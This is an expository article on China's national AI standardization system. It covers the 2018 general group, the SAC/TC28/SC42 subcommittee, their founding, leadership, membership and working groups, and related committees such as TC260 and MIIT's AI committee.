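# China's national AI standards bodies: the 2018 general group and the SAC/TC28/SC42 subcommittee

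## How China makes standards, and who handled AI before 2018

China has two national bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) standards. The National Artificial Intelligence Standardization General Group, set up in January 2018, coordinates the work. The subcommittee SAC/TC28/SC42, set up in spring 2020, drafts the standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which is under the industry ministry, leads the general group and runs the subcommittee's secretariat. Both bodies are hard to understand without knowing the state system they belong to, which has its own ranks, codes and legal categories.

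A standard is an agreed technical requirement, such as a set of definitions, a file format, a test method or a safety limit. In China the government writes the rules of procedure for making standards, according to *Standards and legislation in China* by the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC), a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. In Europe the organisations that publish standards often write these rules themselves.

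### The types of standard and their force

The Standardization Law is the legal basis for China's standards. China's legislature revised it on 4 November 2017 by 148 votes to 1, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China*. The revision took effect on 1 January 2018, the month the general group began. AppInChina's English text, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), lists five classes of standard: national, sector, local, association and enterprise. Only national standards can be mandatory.

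The letter codes for national standards appear in measures that the market regulator issued in September 2022, which SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) translates. Those measures took effect in March 2023 and replaced a set from 1990, so both AI bodies started life under the older rules. The types that matter most for AI are these:

| Type | Who issues it | Purpose | Force |
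|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council (China's cabinet), or a body it authorises | Health, safety, national security, the environment, basic economic and social management | Binding: nobody may make, sell, import or provide what fails it |
| Voluntary national standard (GB/T) | The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) | Basic and general requirements that complement the mandatory ones | The state encourages its use |
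| National technical guidance document (GB/Z) | SAC | Technology that is still developing and needs guidance | Guidance only |
| Sector standard | The ministry for the industry, which files it with SAC | Needs of one industry nationwide where no GB/T exists | Voluntary |
| Association standard | A professional society, trade association, chamber of commerce or industry alliance | Market and innovation needs | Members agree to adopt it, or anyone may adopt it voluntarily |

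The 2017 reform introduced association standards, which can later become national standards if they work well. Before the reform, the government held most of the power to set standards, and SESEC judged that the government still played the leading role afterwards.

A GB/T standard is voluntary, but it binds a company that has declared it. The law requires companies to declare publicly which standards they follow, including voluntary ones, and their products must then meet those standards. If the products do not, the company bears civil liability. The 2022 measures also encourage the use of voluntary standards in government procurement, infrastructure and public services, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to comply.

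Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) argued in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that China's policy-oriented domestic standards act more like regulation. Such a standard often fills in the details of a higher-level law, and companies can be audited against it even though it is not formally binding. One of their examples, a standard on personal information security, is meant to give users more control over how companies handle their data. They give no count of audits, so it is hard to know how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, because a company has little reason to treat a standard as optional once an auditor uses it as a checklist.

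### From the market regulator to the working group

SAC manages the whole system. The State Council gave it that job in August 2001 through *国家质量监督检验检疫总局职能配置内设机构和人员编制规定* (2001), an order from its General Office on the duties and staffing of the quality-inspection administration, which SAC then belonged to. That administration merged into the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) in April 2018, and SAC has belonged to SAMR since then. The general group began three months before the merger, when SAC was still part of the quality-inspection administration.

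For voluntary standards, SAC approves projects and later numbers and issues the finished texts. National technical committees draft the standards, collect comments, hold the technical review and later explain the standards to those who use them. ANSI's *SAC Announces Draft Methods for the Administration of National Technical Committees* (2016) reports that there were 536 committees and 720 subcommittees as of 2015. (ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, represents the United States in international standards work.) A committee covers a field and a subcommittee covers part of it. The term "working group" is used more loosely, both for standing bodies on a topic such as big data and for groups that exist only to draft a single standard.

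SAC can authorise a ministry to guide a technical committee, which then submits its proposals for new standards to SAC through that ministry. In information technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) guides the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28, or TC28). MIIT also issues sector standards for the industries it oversees.

Committee members have jobs elsewhere, so they rely heavily on the secretariat. The rules for the secretariat of a subcommittee on ocean-survey methods (the Second Institute of Oceanography's *全国海洋标准化技术委员会海洋调查技术与方法分技术委员会秘书处工作细则*) show what the job involves. The secretariat is the permanent office and handles all daily business, under a secretary-general who answers to the chair. The host institute provides the premises and funding, includes the secretariat's tasks in its own work plan, and assigns the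 clerks from its own staff. It also nominates the secretary-general, whom SAC must approve.

CESI holds the secretariat of TC28. It is subordinate to MIIT and is also called the Fourth Electronics Research Institute. Ding and colleagues call it the main player in Chinese standards for information and communications technology. If TC28's secretariat works like the oceanographers', the people who prepare its meetings and papers work for an MIIT institute, while SAC keeps the power to approve national standards.

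### Mirror committees and ISO/IEC SC 42

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through national members, and SAC represents China in both. A mirror committee is a national committee that follows an international one, settles the country's position and nominates the experts who attend. TC28 mirrors JTC 1, the ISO and IEC joint committee for information technology.

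The pairing of TC28 with JTC 1 extends to their subcommittees and their numbers. In both committees, SC24 deals with computer graphics, SC35 with user interfaces and SC37 with biometrics. The Chinese AI subcommittee likewise takes its number from its international counterpart, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (ISO/IEC SC 42 for short), so "SC 42" on its own is ambiguous.

JTC 1 decided to create ISO/IEC SC 42 on 6 October 2017, at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok. The founding papers, which IEC (2017) sent to its management board for a vote, show that the resolution was unanimous and that 18 national bodies, including China's, supported it. ANSI received the secretariat, and Wael Diab became chair. The resolution also notes that China offered to host the first meeting and was interested in a vice-chair post through an ISO scheme that pairs national bodies.

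The usual founding date of 2017 is the date of that decision, but ratification took longer. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), ISO's management board commented on the proposal, the subcommittee responded at its first meeting in April 2018, and the ISO and IEC boards then completed the ratification.

Diab was then a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and this has influenced accounts of which country gained what. Ding and colleagues, relying on people familiar with the process, reported a hotly contested election for the secretariat. They described Diab's selection and the choice of Beijing for the first meeting as a consolation of sorts for China. His selection is doubtful as a consolation, because ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists him under the American national body, and ISOfocus, ISO's magazine, counts both the secretariat and the chair as positions held by the United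 States. China's offer to host the meeting in Beijing was in the resolution that gave ANSI the secretariat, which is equally consistent with a bargain and an ordinary invitation. According to ISO, Diab's term as chair runs to the end of 2027, and ANSI still holds the secretariat.

The first meeting took place in Beijing in April 2018. China had no AI subcommittee to mirror the international one, so CESI coordinated a large delegation under its vice president, Sun Wenlong. The delegation included companies such as Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime and iFlytek, and academics from Peking University, Renmin University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It presented a white paper on AI standardization that CESI had compiled that January. Nineteen countries were full members of the international subcommittee.

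The meeting created one working group, on foundational standards, and three study groups, on computational approaches, trustworthiness, and use cases. A CESI official became convener of the study group on computational approaches. Ding and colleagues name him as Liu Yuli, but ISO/IEC JTC 1's own list of past officers, which is the safer source, has Tangli Liu. Ding and colleagues thought that this strong start and the subcommittee's wide planned scope could give Chinese participants influence over ethical and social norms as well as technical ones. The Chinese share of formal posts has stayed modest. The study group's topic later got a full working group, which Liu also convened at first. In November 2024 it was still the only one of the five working groups with a Chinese convener.

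### AI work inside TC28 before it had a home

Before 2018 China had no committee dedicated to AI standards, though it was already doing a good deal of AI standards work under other names. Zhao (2020), in a note for SESEC on the creation of the AI subcommittee, wrote that TC28 had been doing most of this work, under the joint leadership of SAC and MIIT. The user-interface subcommittee had working groups for voice interaction, control by body movement and brain-computer interaction. A separate subcommittee handled biometrics.

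*Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021), a later CESI paper put into English by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives more detail. The biometrics subcommittee wrote standards for fingerprints, facial recognition and the sampling of biometric features. The graphics subcommittee covered image processing and augmented reality. TC28's working groups on big data, cloud computing, the internet of things and sensor networks dealt more with the data, computing power and connected devices that AI runs on than with AI itself.

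Committees other than TC28 did some of the work. TC159, the committee for automation systems, handled robots. CESI's January 2018 paper, translated by CSET as *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2018), also surveys the national committees for audio and video, information security and intelligent transport.

An appendix to that paper lists about 200 AI-related standards, some already published, others in progress or only proposed. Twenty of them, as Ding and colleagues noted, were on their way to adoption by ISO and IEC. Nineteen of those concerned biometrics and one concerned robots. The older subcommittees had therefore taken Chinese work to the international bodies almost entirely in biometrics. Questions that cut across all of AI, such as common terms or what makes a system trustworthy, fell outside their remits. CESI likewise concluded in its preface that "scattered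 standardization efforts" could not fully support the field. CESI had an interest in that conclusion, since it stood to run whatever replaced those efforts, but the appendix supports it.

### Why the State Council wanted AI standards

The political push for AI standards came from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. The plan is best known for its goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, but it also mentions standards throughout (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council first argued for them on the grounds of rivalry, observing that the major developed countries were stepping up their plans for core technology, talent, and standards and regulations. It then listed standards systems among the things China urgently needed to improve, and set a target of having a first set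 of AI technology standards by 2020.

A short passage near the end of the plan calls for research on a framework of AI standards under four principles: security, availability, interoperability and traceability. Standards were to follow for the basics of AI, interoperability, applications in particular industries, network security and privacy. Industry associations were to move quickly on standards for self-driving vehicles and service robots. The State Council also encouraged Chinese companies to join or lead the writing of international standards, and wanted Chinese technical standards to "go out" so that Chinese AI products could find buyers abroad. Elsewhere, the plan calls for stronger systems of military and civilian AI standards.

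Setting standards offered money as well as prestige. A technical standard can include patented technology, and the patent's owner then collects royalties from everyone who builds to the standard. Ding and colleagues listed this among the government's motives, along with the hope that tested and reliable products would prevent a public backlash. They also cited an old grievance that China had been absent when others set the rules of the global internet.

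In its white paper six months later, CESI also argued that international work on AI standards had barely begun, that China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line", and that a country that moved fast could take the lead.

The plan's passage on standards did not assign the work to any body. MIIT took up part of that work in December 2017 with a three-year action plan, which proposed a system of standards for the AI industry and a way to evaluate AI products. The general group was set up in January 2018.

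## The general group of 2018 and how it divides the work

### The founding in January 2018

SAC approved the general group in January 2018, along with an expert group to advise it. The best source for the founding is CESI's *人工智能标准化白皮书（2018 版）* (2018), the Chinese original of the January white paper. A short passage describes what each group does and places the general group's secretariat at CESI. It gives the month of approval but not the day.

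The date and names come from a single 21st Century Business Herald report, in a machine-translated repost titled *National Artificial Intelligence Standardization Overall Group established to promote AI standardization process*. According to the report, SAC formally established both the general group and the advisory group on 18 January. Zhao Bo, the head of CESI, took charge of the general group, and Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering took charge of the advisers. The deputy heads came from Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Beihang University, an institute for instrumentation technology and "HKUST" in the translation. "HKUST" is probably the speech-recognition company iFlytek rather than the Hong Kong university, because iFlytek's Chinese name begins with a common abbreviation for a university of science and technology, and a vice president of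 "HKUST" talks in the article about what AI businesses need.

The repost is a weak source, but other evidence fits it. The white paper, CESI (2018), went up on the institute's website on 24 January and described both groups, so SAC's approval came by then. China Policy's *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration*, on an August 2020 conference, also dates the groups to January 2018 and identifies Zhao as CESI's director.

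The Herald presented the founding as a response to MIIT's three-year action plan of December 2017, while SESEC's *SAC/TC28/SC42 AI Standards Week in 2025* traces it to the State Council's plan of July 2017. The two explanations are compatible, since the opening paragraph of MIIT's plan, *促进新一代人工智能产业发展三年行动计划（2018-2020 年）* (2017), states that the ministry drew it up to carry out the State Council's.

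CESI gave a more practical reason in the white paper. AI work was scattered among committees with no mechanism to coordinate them, and CESI warned that the boundaries between them needed to be clarified to avoid duplicate work.

### Three tasks

The general group's planning task is to draw up the national system of AI standards and the policies that support it. A "standards system" is a diagram of coded boxes with a list of standards under each. The list shows gaps and duplicates before anyone starts drafting.

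Its coordinating task covers the content of national standards and the assignment of each standard to a home committee, which Chinese officials call *guikou* (归口). The white paper shows why AI needed such coordination. In 2018 TC28's biometrics subcommittee was working on general technical requirements for fingerprint and face recognition equipment. The information security committee, SAC/TC260 (TC260), was meanwhile working on technical requirements for fingerprint recognition systems and on security requirements for online face recognition. A manufacturer of fingerprint readers could easily have faced two sets of requirements from two national committees. The founding passage uses the verb "coordinate" for this task but does not expressly give the general group power to decide.

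The remaining task is to link basic standards, which apply to all AI, with standards for particular industries. CESI called this link a "transmission mechanism", but the founding passage describes no procedure for it. Large language models offer a possible example. CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) lists a published national standard on testing large models in general, and planned guidance documents on evaluating models for the electric power industry and for oil and petrochemicals. TC28 works on standards of this kind with the committees for coal, finance, steel, medical devices, and oil and gas.

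Under the founding passage, the general group also has the supporting duties of running trials of standards, training people to use them, and organising China's part in international work. It may also set up topic groups for particular jobs. The expert advisory group comments on all of this and, according to the passage, is also meant to "guide" the general group's work. SESEC describes the advisory group more modestly as a think tank.

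Through these duties, the general group deals with the whole list of standards and with the technical committees that draft them. It does not draft standards itself, and approving them is SAC's job.

SAC has authority over the national standards committees, and the general group gives it a place to work out a division of labour among them before approving projects. These committees include TC28, TC260, and those for automation, audio and video, and intelligent transport. A drafting committee could hardly have divided the work, because a new AI subcommittee inside TC28 would have had no standing to tell TC260 what to write.

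### The white paper of 2018

The white paper was the first plan of this kind for AI. CESI compiled it under the guidance of SAC's second industrial department, though Ding and colleagues treated it as a SAC publication. Thirty organisations contributed, including CESI. Twenty-one were companies, among them the Chinese arms of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. Ding and colleagues pointed out that no major civil society groups took part, although such groups led similar discussions in the United States.

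The plan has six parts, five of them stacked in layers. The bottom layer is basic standards for terms, reference architecture, data and testing. The layers above it cover, in order, platforms and supporting technology such as chips and cloud computing, key technologies such as machine learning and computer vision, products and services, and applications in particular industries. The sixth part, security and ethics, runs alongside all five layers.

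CESI also listed the standards that China needed most urgently. Ding and colleagues counted 23, but the table in the Chinese original has 31 numbered entries. A page break after entry 23 may explain the lower figure. Seventeen of the 31 entries concern key technologies, and eight of those deal with voice interaction, including a guide for assessing smart speakers. Only one entry concerns security, and none concerns ethics. The list therefore reflects the products that Chinese companies were already selling more than the white paper's long discussion of risk.

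That discussion sets out ethical principles, and here too the counts differ. Ding and colleagues found four, while the Chinese text has two main principles and divides one of them in two:

- **Human interests.** AI should serve human interests as its final goal. CESI's example of a failure is a university that trains an admissions algorithm on past decisions and so perpetuates old discrimination.
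- **Responsibility.** Both the development and the use of AI need clear lines of accountability.
  - In development this requires transparency: people should know how and why a system reached a decision.
  - In use it requires rights to match responsibilities. Companies should accept supervision of their algorithms and reviews of their commercial applications, but may still protect core parameters as trade secrets.

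### From the white paper to the national guidelines

The white paper was not binding. A plan with official backing followed in August 2020, when the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Science and Technology and MIIT published the *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards*.

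The guidelines have eight parts, which closely match the white paper's six. They split platforms and supporting technology into two parts, do the same with key technologies, and keep the other four almost unchanged. They also add newer subjects such as quantum computing and computing modelled on the brain. This suggests that the 2018 design was the starting point, as one would expect if the general group did the planning SAC had given it. Turning the design into policy still required five government bodies.

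The guidelines called for China to settle the overall design and finish preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. China Policy overstated this as a target to devise twenty standards. By 2023 China was to have an initial system in place, with priority for standards on data, algorithms, systems and services.

CESI's 2021 white paper shows that the general group's standing had changed. The edition that CSET translated lists the general group and the AI subcommittee as the "guidance units", a role that a department of SAC had filled in 2018. CESI, which ran the secretariats of both bodies, again compiled the paper.

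In 2024, MIIT and three other government bodies issued a newer plan, the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*. It added large models, software agents and embodied AI (AI in robots and other physical machines), and replaced the heading "ethics" with "governance". The target was more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026.

### Other bodies that write AI standards

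In 2018, TC260 was already working on the security of biometrics, cars and factories. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) reports that it has since become one of the two main drafters of AI standards, alongside TC28. Its best-known AI text sets basic security requirements for generative AI services. These cover risks in training data and output, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial law and infringement of other people's rights. Zhu traces the requirements to the interim measures on generative AI that seven government departments had issued, which ties TC260's work closely to regulation.

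MIIT's AI committee, MIIT/TC1, is much newer. It first met in Beijing on 27 December 2024, according to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*. Its 41 members include managers from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI Standardization Technical Committee* (2024) reported. All four companies had contributed to the 2018 white paper. The chairman is Zheng Zhiming, a mathematician and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the committee's second plenary of 2025 drew over 500 participants, SESEC reported.

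The committee writes sector standards, according to Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024), while the AI subcommittee writes national ones, but their subjects are much harder to tell apart. The committee's remit in MIIT's founding plan includes terminology, testing, datasets, hardware, large models, risk, ethics and information security. The plan puts the secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another MIIT institute.

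| Body | What it writes | Secretariat | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| General group | No standards; plans and coordinates | CESI | The national system of AI standards |
| TC28, including the AI subcommittee | National standards | CESI | Key technologies, software, computing hardware, trustworthiness, management |
| TC260 | National standards | CESI | Security of generative AI, identification of AI-generated content |
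| MIIT's AI committee | Sector standards | CAICT | Key technologies; its remit also covers data, models, risk and ethics |

Security is one area of overlap. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a security committee can interpret its remit broadly. TC260's rules on discriminatory output could also fall under the AI subcommittee's work on trustworthiness, and the founding plan for MIIT's committee includes risk and information security.

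The committees also overlap on key technologies. According to CESI's 2025 report, both TC28 and MIIT's committee are working on machine learning, computer vision and speech, and are preparing standards for agents and embodied AI. Sector standards may only fill gaps in the national ones, but that rule does little to divide the work while both committees are still at the research stage.

### The July 2025 plenary and the evidence of coordination

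The general group held a plenary in Beijing on 8 July 2025, at the start of the AI subcommittee's annual standards week. More than 600 people attended the week's meeting. Yang Xudong, CESI's president, presented the group's work report and named five priorities: benchmarks for computing power, evaluation of large models, guidance on choosing and using them, embodied AI, and protocols for agents.

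CESI, which speaks for the coordinating body, has its own stake in at least one of these priority fields. It has built a large-model benchmark called LMBench, which it promotes as a reference for companies choosing a model. It has used LMBench to evaluate models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile, for a list of approved models.

The report is still the best evidence that somebody is dividing the work, because it assigns subjects to committees in some detail. In hardware, one committee covers semiconductor materials, another chip performance, and TC28 the connections between processors and the design of computing centres. A separate data committee covers training datasets. In security, TC260 covers generative AI and content identification, while TC28 covers trustworthiness and management. There is no documented case of the general group choosing between two committees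 that wanted the same standard.

Committees also coordinate directly. SESEC reported that in May 2025 the AI subcommittee and a group from the audio and video committee met to work on grading the intelligence of AI devices. According to SESEC, MIIT's committee also has an arrangement with the AI committee of the China Communications Standards Association, an industry body, to divide responsibilities and coordinate early reviews of draft standards. Wen Ku, who announced the arrangement in July 2025, chairs the association and advises MIIT's committee.

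The general group may not have much to settle between TC28 and TC260. Zhu notes that CESI runs both secretariats, so it can resolve many overlaps internally. Overlaps with MIIT's committee are harder to settle because CAICT runs it. CESI apparently has a vice-chair's seat there, which gives it influence but not control, and CESI's own report still shows TC28 and MIIT's committee working on the same key technologies with no division of work between them.

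## The AI subcommittee: founding, leadership, members and working groups

### Founding and scope

SAC approved the AI subcommittee on 18 March 2020, according to CESI's work report of July 2025. Zhao, writing on 27 April 2020, said it was founded that month. The March date is better because CESI runs the secretariat and gives the exact day of a formal decision. April may be when the news came out, since CESI published a list of the subcommittee's projects along with the news. The subcommittee held its first plenary on 6 August.

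Several English-language pages also give the subcommittee the wrong parent. China Policy placed it under TC260, the information security committee, and EqualOcean, a business news site, placed it under a committee for educational technology. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* gives the correct code, "TC 28/SC 42", but pairs it with the name of the information security committee. TC28 and TC260 are easy to confuse because their names differed by one word ("technology" in one, "security" in the other) and CESI hosts both secretariats. Their international counterparts are different. TC260 mirrors SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for information security, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025).

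The subcommittee writes and revises national standards on the foundations of AI, its technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. It began with four projects, which Zhao lists:

- AI terminology
- a technical framework for knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked entities
- a format for representing and compressing convolutional neural networks, a type of model used largely for images
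- the provision of computing resources on AI platforms

All four have project numbers from 2019, so TC28 had opened them before the subcommittee existed. At least two appear to have become national standards in 2022. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) includes nearly identical titles on knowledge graphs and platform computing resources.

CESI held the launch conference on 6 August 2020 jointly with iFlytek and Youtu, an AI laboratory of Tencent. Wu (2020) reported for SESEC that more than 70 experts attended the plenary in Beijing and another 300 joined online. The plenary set up a general working group and four research groups, on models and algorithms, chips and systems, products and services, and trustworthiness. It also reviewed the charter and a work plan for the rest of the year. Much of the plan covered administrative tasks, such as creating a logo, an online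 platform, rules for recruiting members and an e-mail account for public comments. It also included a research report on "new infrastructure", the government's label for a group of investment priorities that includes AI.

The subcommittee's general working group of August 2020 is separate from the national general group of 2018. It is probably the group that later sources call "basic standards", because SESEC dates that group to the same plenary and the group counts match. SESEC counted eight groups at the second plenary, probably in July 2021, and described three of them, for computer vision, knowledge graphs and automated driving, as newly established. The other five are the four research groups and the basic standards group.

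### The chair, the vice-chairs and TC28's officers

The first chair was Lin Ning, a former Communist Party secretary of CESI, so the chair and the secretariat came from the same institute. China Policy also named three vice-chairs: Tao Jianhua of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huang Tiejun of Peking University and Wu Fei of Zhejiang University. Lin was still chair and Wu still a vice-chair at the December 2023 plenary, according to SESEC's *The Plenary Meeting of SAC/TC28/SC42 Artificial Intelligence* (2023). SESEC's accounts of the 2025 meetings do not identify the chair, so it is uncertain whether Lin still holds the post.

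No public source names a secretary-general of the subcommittee. Fan Kefeng, a vice president of CESI, was secretary-general of the subcommittee's parent committee, TC28, in July 2025. Readers of the meeting reports could easily think Fan held that post in the subcommittee, because Fan opened its plenary that month and presented its work in December.

TC28 began a new term under new leaders on 29 May 2026, with Xiong Jijun, a vice minister at MIIT, as chair and Liu Xiangang, another CESI vice president, as secretary-general, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026). The committee has 114 members, and CESI keeps the secretariat.

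The sources disagree about TC28's vice-chairs. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists five: three from MIIT departments, one from the equipment department of the Central Military Commission, and one from the state agency for the defence industry. In its news item, SESEC also calls Liu Hongsheng, who heads SAC's department for standards technology, a vice-chair, but Liu's name is not on the roster. The roster lists Huang Tiejun, the AI subcommittee's vice-chair in 2020, as an ordinary member.

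The parent committee's new leaders matter to the subcommittee because AI is high on their agenda. At the opening meeting, SAC administrator Deng Zhiyong set TC28 four priorities, three of which mention AI. Xiong's list of tasks included supporting companies in leading key standards.

### Expert members and member organisations

In July 2025 the subcommittee had 62 expert members and 602 member organisations, and both figures appear in accounts of its membership. The experts make up the committee itself, much as the 114 people on TC28's roster make up TC28. The organisations take part in the wider work, largely through the working groups. SESEC calls them "enterprise members", but China Policy's term "institutional members" is more accurate, because hospitals can join the medical group.

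| Meeting | Working groups | Expert members | Member organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 5 | 48 | 173 |
| July 2021 (probable year) | 8 | Not reported | 288 |
| December 2023 | 14 | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2025 | 27 | 62 | 602 |

The number of organisations more than tripled in five years, while the committee itself gained only 14 people. SESEC's *SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that TC28 as a whole had over 2,000 member organisations in July 2025, spread over 20 subcommittees and 24 working groups of its own.

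These figures count all who have signed up, though far fewer may do the work. The secretariat also manages the list of Chinese experts registered with ISO/IEC SC 42. SESEC reported that in December 2023 the secretariat announced it would remove 42 of the 85 experts for inactivity. After a new round of recruitment, the list had 106 experts in July 2025. SESEC mentions no similar check on the 602 organisations.

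According to EqualOcean, the first members came from organisations including CESI, the Institute of Automation, Peking University, Tencent, Huawei, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and SenseTime, which was already leading national work on facial recognition standards. EqualOcean presented the 48 members as organisations, but China Policy counted 48 individual experts.

### From five working groups to 27

The subcommittee added six groups between the second plenary and December 2023, raising the total from eight to 14. The new groups covered intelligent computing, electric power, smart living, humanoid robots, open source and medicine. The National Health Commission was to lead the medical group. In 2024 the subcommittee added 12 more, ten of them for industries: steel, transport, mining, oil and petrochemicals, communications, media, ports, construction, finance and logistics. The other two covered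 testing benchmarks and the development of AI in a particular region.

Fourteen groups and the 12 of 2024 make 26, but SESEC counted 27 in July 2025, and an organisation chart that CESI showed at the same meeting has 28. The two additional groups on the chart are one for scientific computing, which the subcommittee had been planning in 2023, and a second regional group. One regional group covers Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao, and the other covers Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei. SESEC probably left out one of the two additional groups.

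Another count from the same meeting gives only 17 groups, ten fewer than SESEC's 27, so it may exclude the ten industry groups of 2024. It cannot be the full total, given the names on CESI's chart.

In 2021 nearly all the subcommittee's groups dealt with a technology. The expansion added groups for industries and regions, which make up about half of those on the 2025 chart. For 2026 the subcommittee planned further groups for non-ferrous metals, petrochemicals, building materials, machinery, cars, electrical equipment and light industry, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

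### The main technical groups and their leaders

SESEC named the leaders of three of the original groups in short introductions that appear to date from about 2021. One introduction covers the basic standards group, and the other two are *Brief introduction to the Model and Algorithm Working Group* and *Brief introduction to the Trustworthiness Research Working Group*.

| Group | Leader | Deputy leaders |
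|---|---|---|
| Basic standards | CESI | Tang Jie (Tsinghua University), Liu Haijun (ZTE) |
| Models and algorithms | Wu Wenjun (Beihang University) | Ma Yanjun (Baidu), Mei Jingqing (Megvii) |
| Trustworthiness | Xue Yunzhi (Institute of Software, Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Wang Xiaoyu (Intellifusion), Jiang Hui (SenseTime), Gao Xuesong (Qingdao Haixin) |

Some of these names may be out of date, because several group leaders changed at the December 2023 plenary. Wu Wenjun attended that plenary as a deputy leader of the national general group, so the two bodies have a link besides their shared host. CESI's influence probably extends to groups it does not lead. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Computer Vision Working Group* gives the same contact number as the one for the basic standards group, so CESI staff apparently handle the daily business of both.

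The basic standards group writes standards on terminology and management systems and handles the subcommittee's dealings with ISO/IEC SC 42. The models and algorithms group had published eight national standards by July 2025, more than any other group whose output SESEC described. They cover deep learning, large models and neural network compression. The group's newer projects cover models that generate code or process speech, and a method for evaluating the alignment of large language models.

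Two groups share the work on computing. The chips and systems group deals with AI hardware and its supporting software, and had published five national standards, including one on testing server performance and one on common interfaces for accelerators from different makers. The intelligent computing group covers compilers, computing centres and the scheduling of computing power. Their work overlaps, and both listed the same project, on training a model across different kinds of AI chip, as a standard in development. SESEC's observers saw many disputes in the intelligent computing group over the names of standards and which specifications to include.

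The trustworthiness group studies how to test and improve the trustworthiness of hardware, datasets, algorithms and whole systems. By July 2025 it had developed 14 standards, but SESEC listed only one of them as a published national standard, on evaluating deep-learning algorithms. A second, on assessing an organisation's ability to manage AI risk, followed in October.

Three working groups joined at the second plenary. The knowledge graph group had published three national standards by July 2025. The computer vision group works on image and video systems for factories, banks, hospitals, security and transport, and its early output included specifications for systems that track people on video. The automated driving group's mission is to write general standards for AI in connected vehicles, such as those for perception and decision-making, according to SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Automated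 Driving Standardisation Working Group*.

### Two groups for embodied intelligence

The subcommittee appears to have renamed its 2023 humanoid robot group the embodied intelligence working group, since the 2025 chart drops the old name and adds the new one. The group writes standards for robot systems, for the data and large models behind them, and for grading their intelligence. In July 2025 most of its drafts were at an early stage, and experts at a meeting that month still had questions about basic definitions and scope. By December the group was discussing a six-level scale and an identification code for each humanoid robot.

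In May 2026 TC28 created an embodied intelligence group, SAC/TC 28/WG 41. Its code places it directly under TC28, outside the AI subcommittee. Neither TC28 nor CESI has publicly explained how it relates to the subcommittee's older embodied intelligence group, which SESEC's announcement of the new group does not mention. TC28 may have moved the subject up a level so that its other subcommittees, such as those for biometrics and user interfaces, could contribute. It may equally intend the two groups to work side by side, in which case someone will have to divide the subject between them. MIIT's AI committee is also preparing standards on embodied intelligence.

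### Who has a seat

Critics can fairly say that companies and the state dominate this system and that civil society is absent. Ding and colleagues noted that civil society was also absent from the 2018 white paper. The fullest evidence since then is TC28's 2026 roster, which lists an employer for each of its 114 members. Fifty-six work for companies, many of them state-owned, 20 for civilian universities, and 13 for the armed forces, including the armed police. The other 25 work for ministries, other public bodies and research institutes. None represents a consumer association, a trade union or a rights group.

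That roster is for the parent committee, which also covers printers and databases, so the AI subcommittee's 62 experts could be a different mix. For instance, three of its first four leaders were academics. But the subcommittee's consultations have also leaned towards industry. In January 2025 CESI gathered 187 requests for standards from what it called "all sectors of society". It then held a closed seminar for 20 organisations from fields such as chips, large models, steel and power, followed by a meeting with 12 technical committees and 13 large state-owned companies.

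The subcommittee also works directly for the government. SESEC reported that by December 2023 it had helped MIIT prepare industrial policies and the Ministry of Science and Technology draft ethical guidelines for AI research.

The absence of civil society matters most in the trustworthiness group. Its early projects included guidelines on ethics and social relations, privacy requirements for machine learning, and a study of algorithmic fairness. All three deputy leaders came from companies, among them SenseTime, which sells facial recognition and so has a direct commercial interest in how strict such requirements are. At the group's July 2025 meeting, one popular view was that the law should set the limits, and industry self-discipline and cooperation among stakeholders should cover the rest. People subject to these systems might well have argued for something stricter.

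Foreign companies, by contrast, have taken part, as IBM and Intel did in the 2018 white paper. Nvidia helped with the benchmark for AI servers, and Siemens helped develop two of the three national standards on large models published in 2025. TC28's roster includes an employee of AMD's Chinese subsidiary and one of Microsoft's. This is good evidence that membership is not limited to Chinese organisations, but it does little to weaken the criticism about civil society, because the foreign participants are also companies that make or sell technology.

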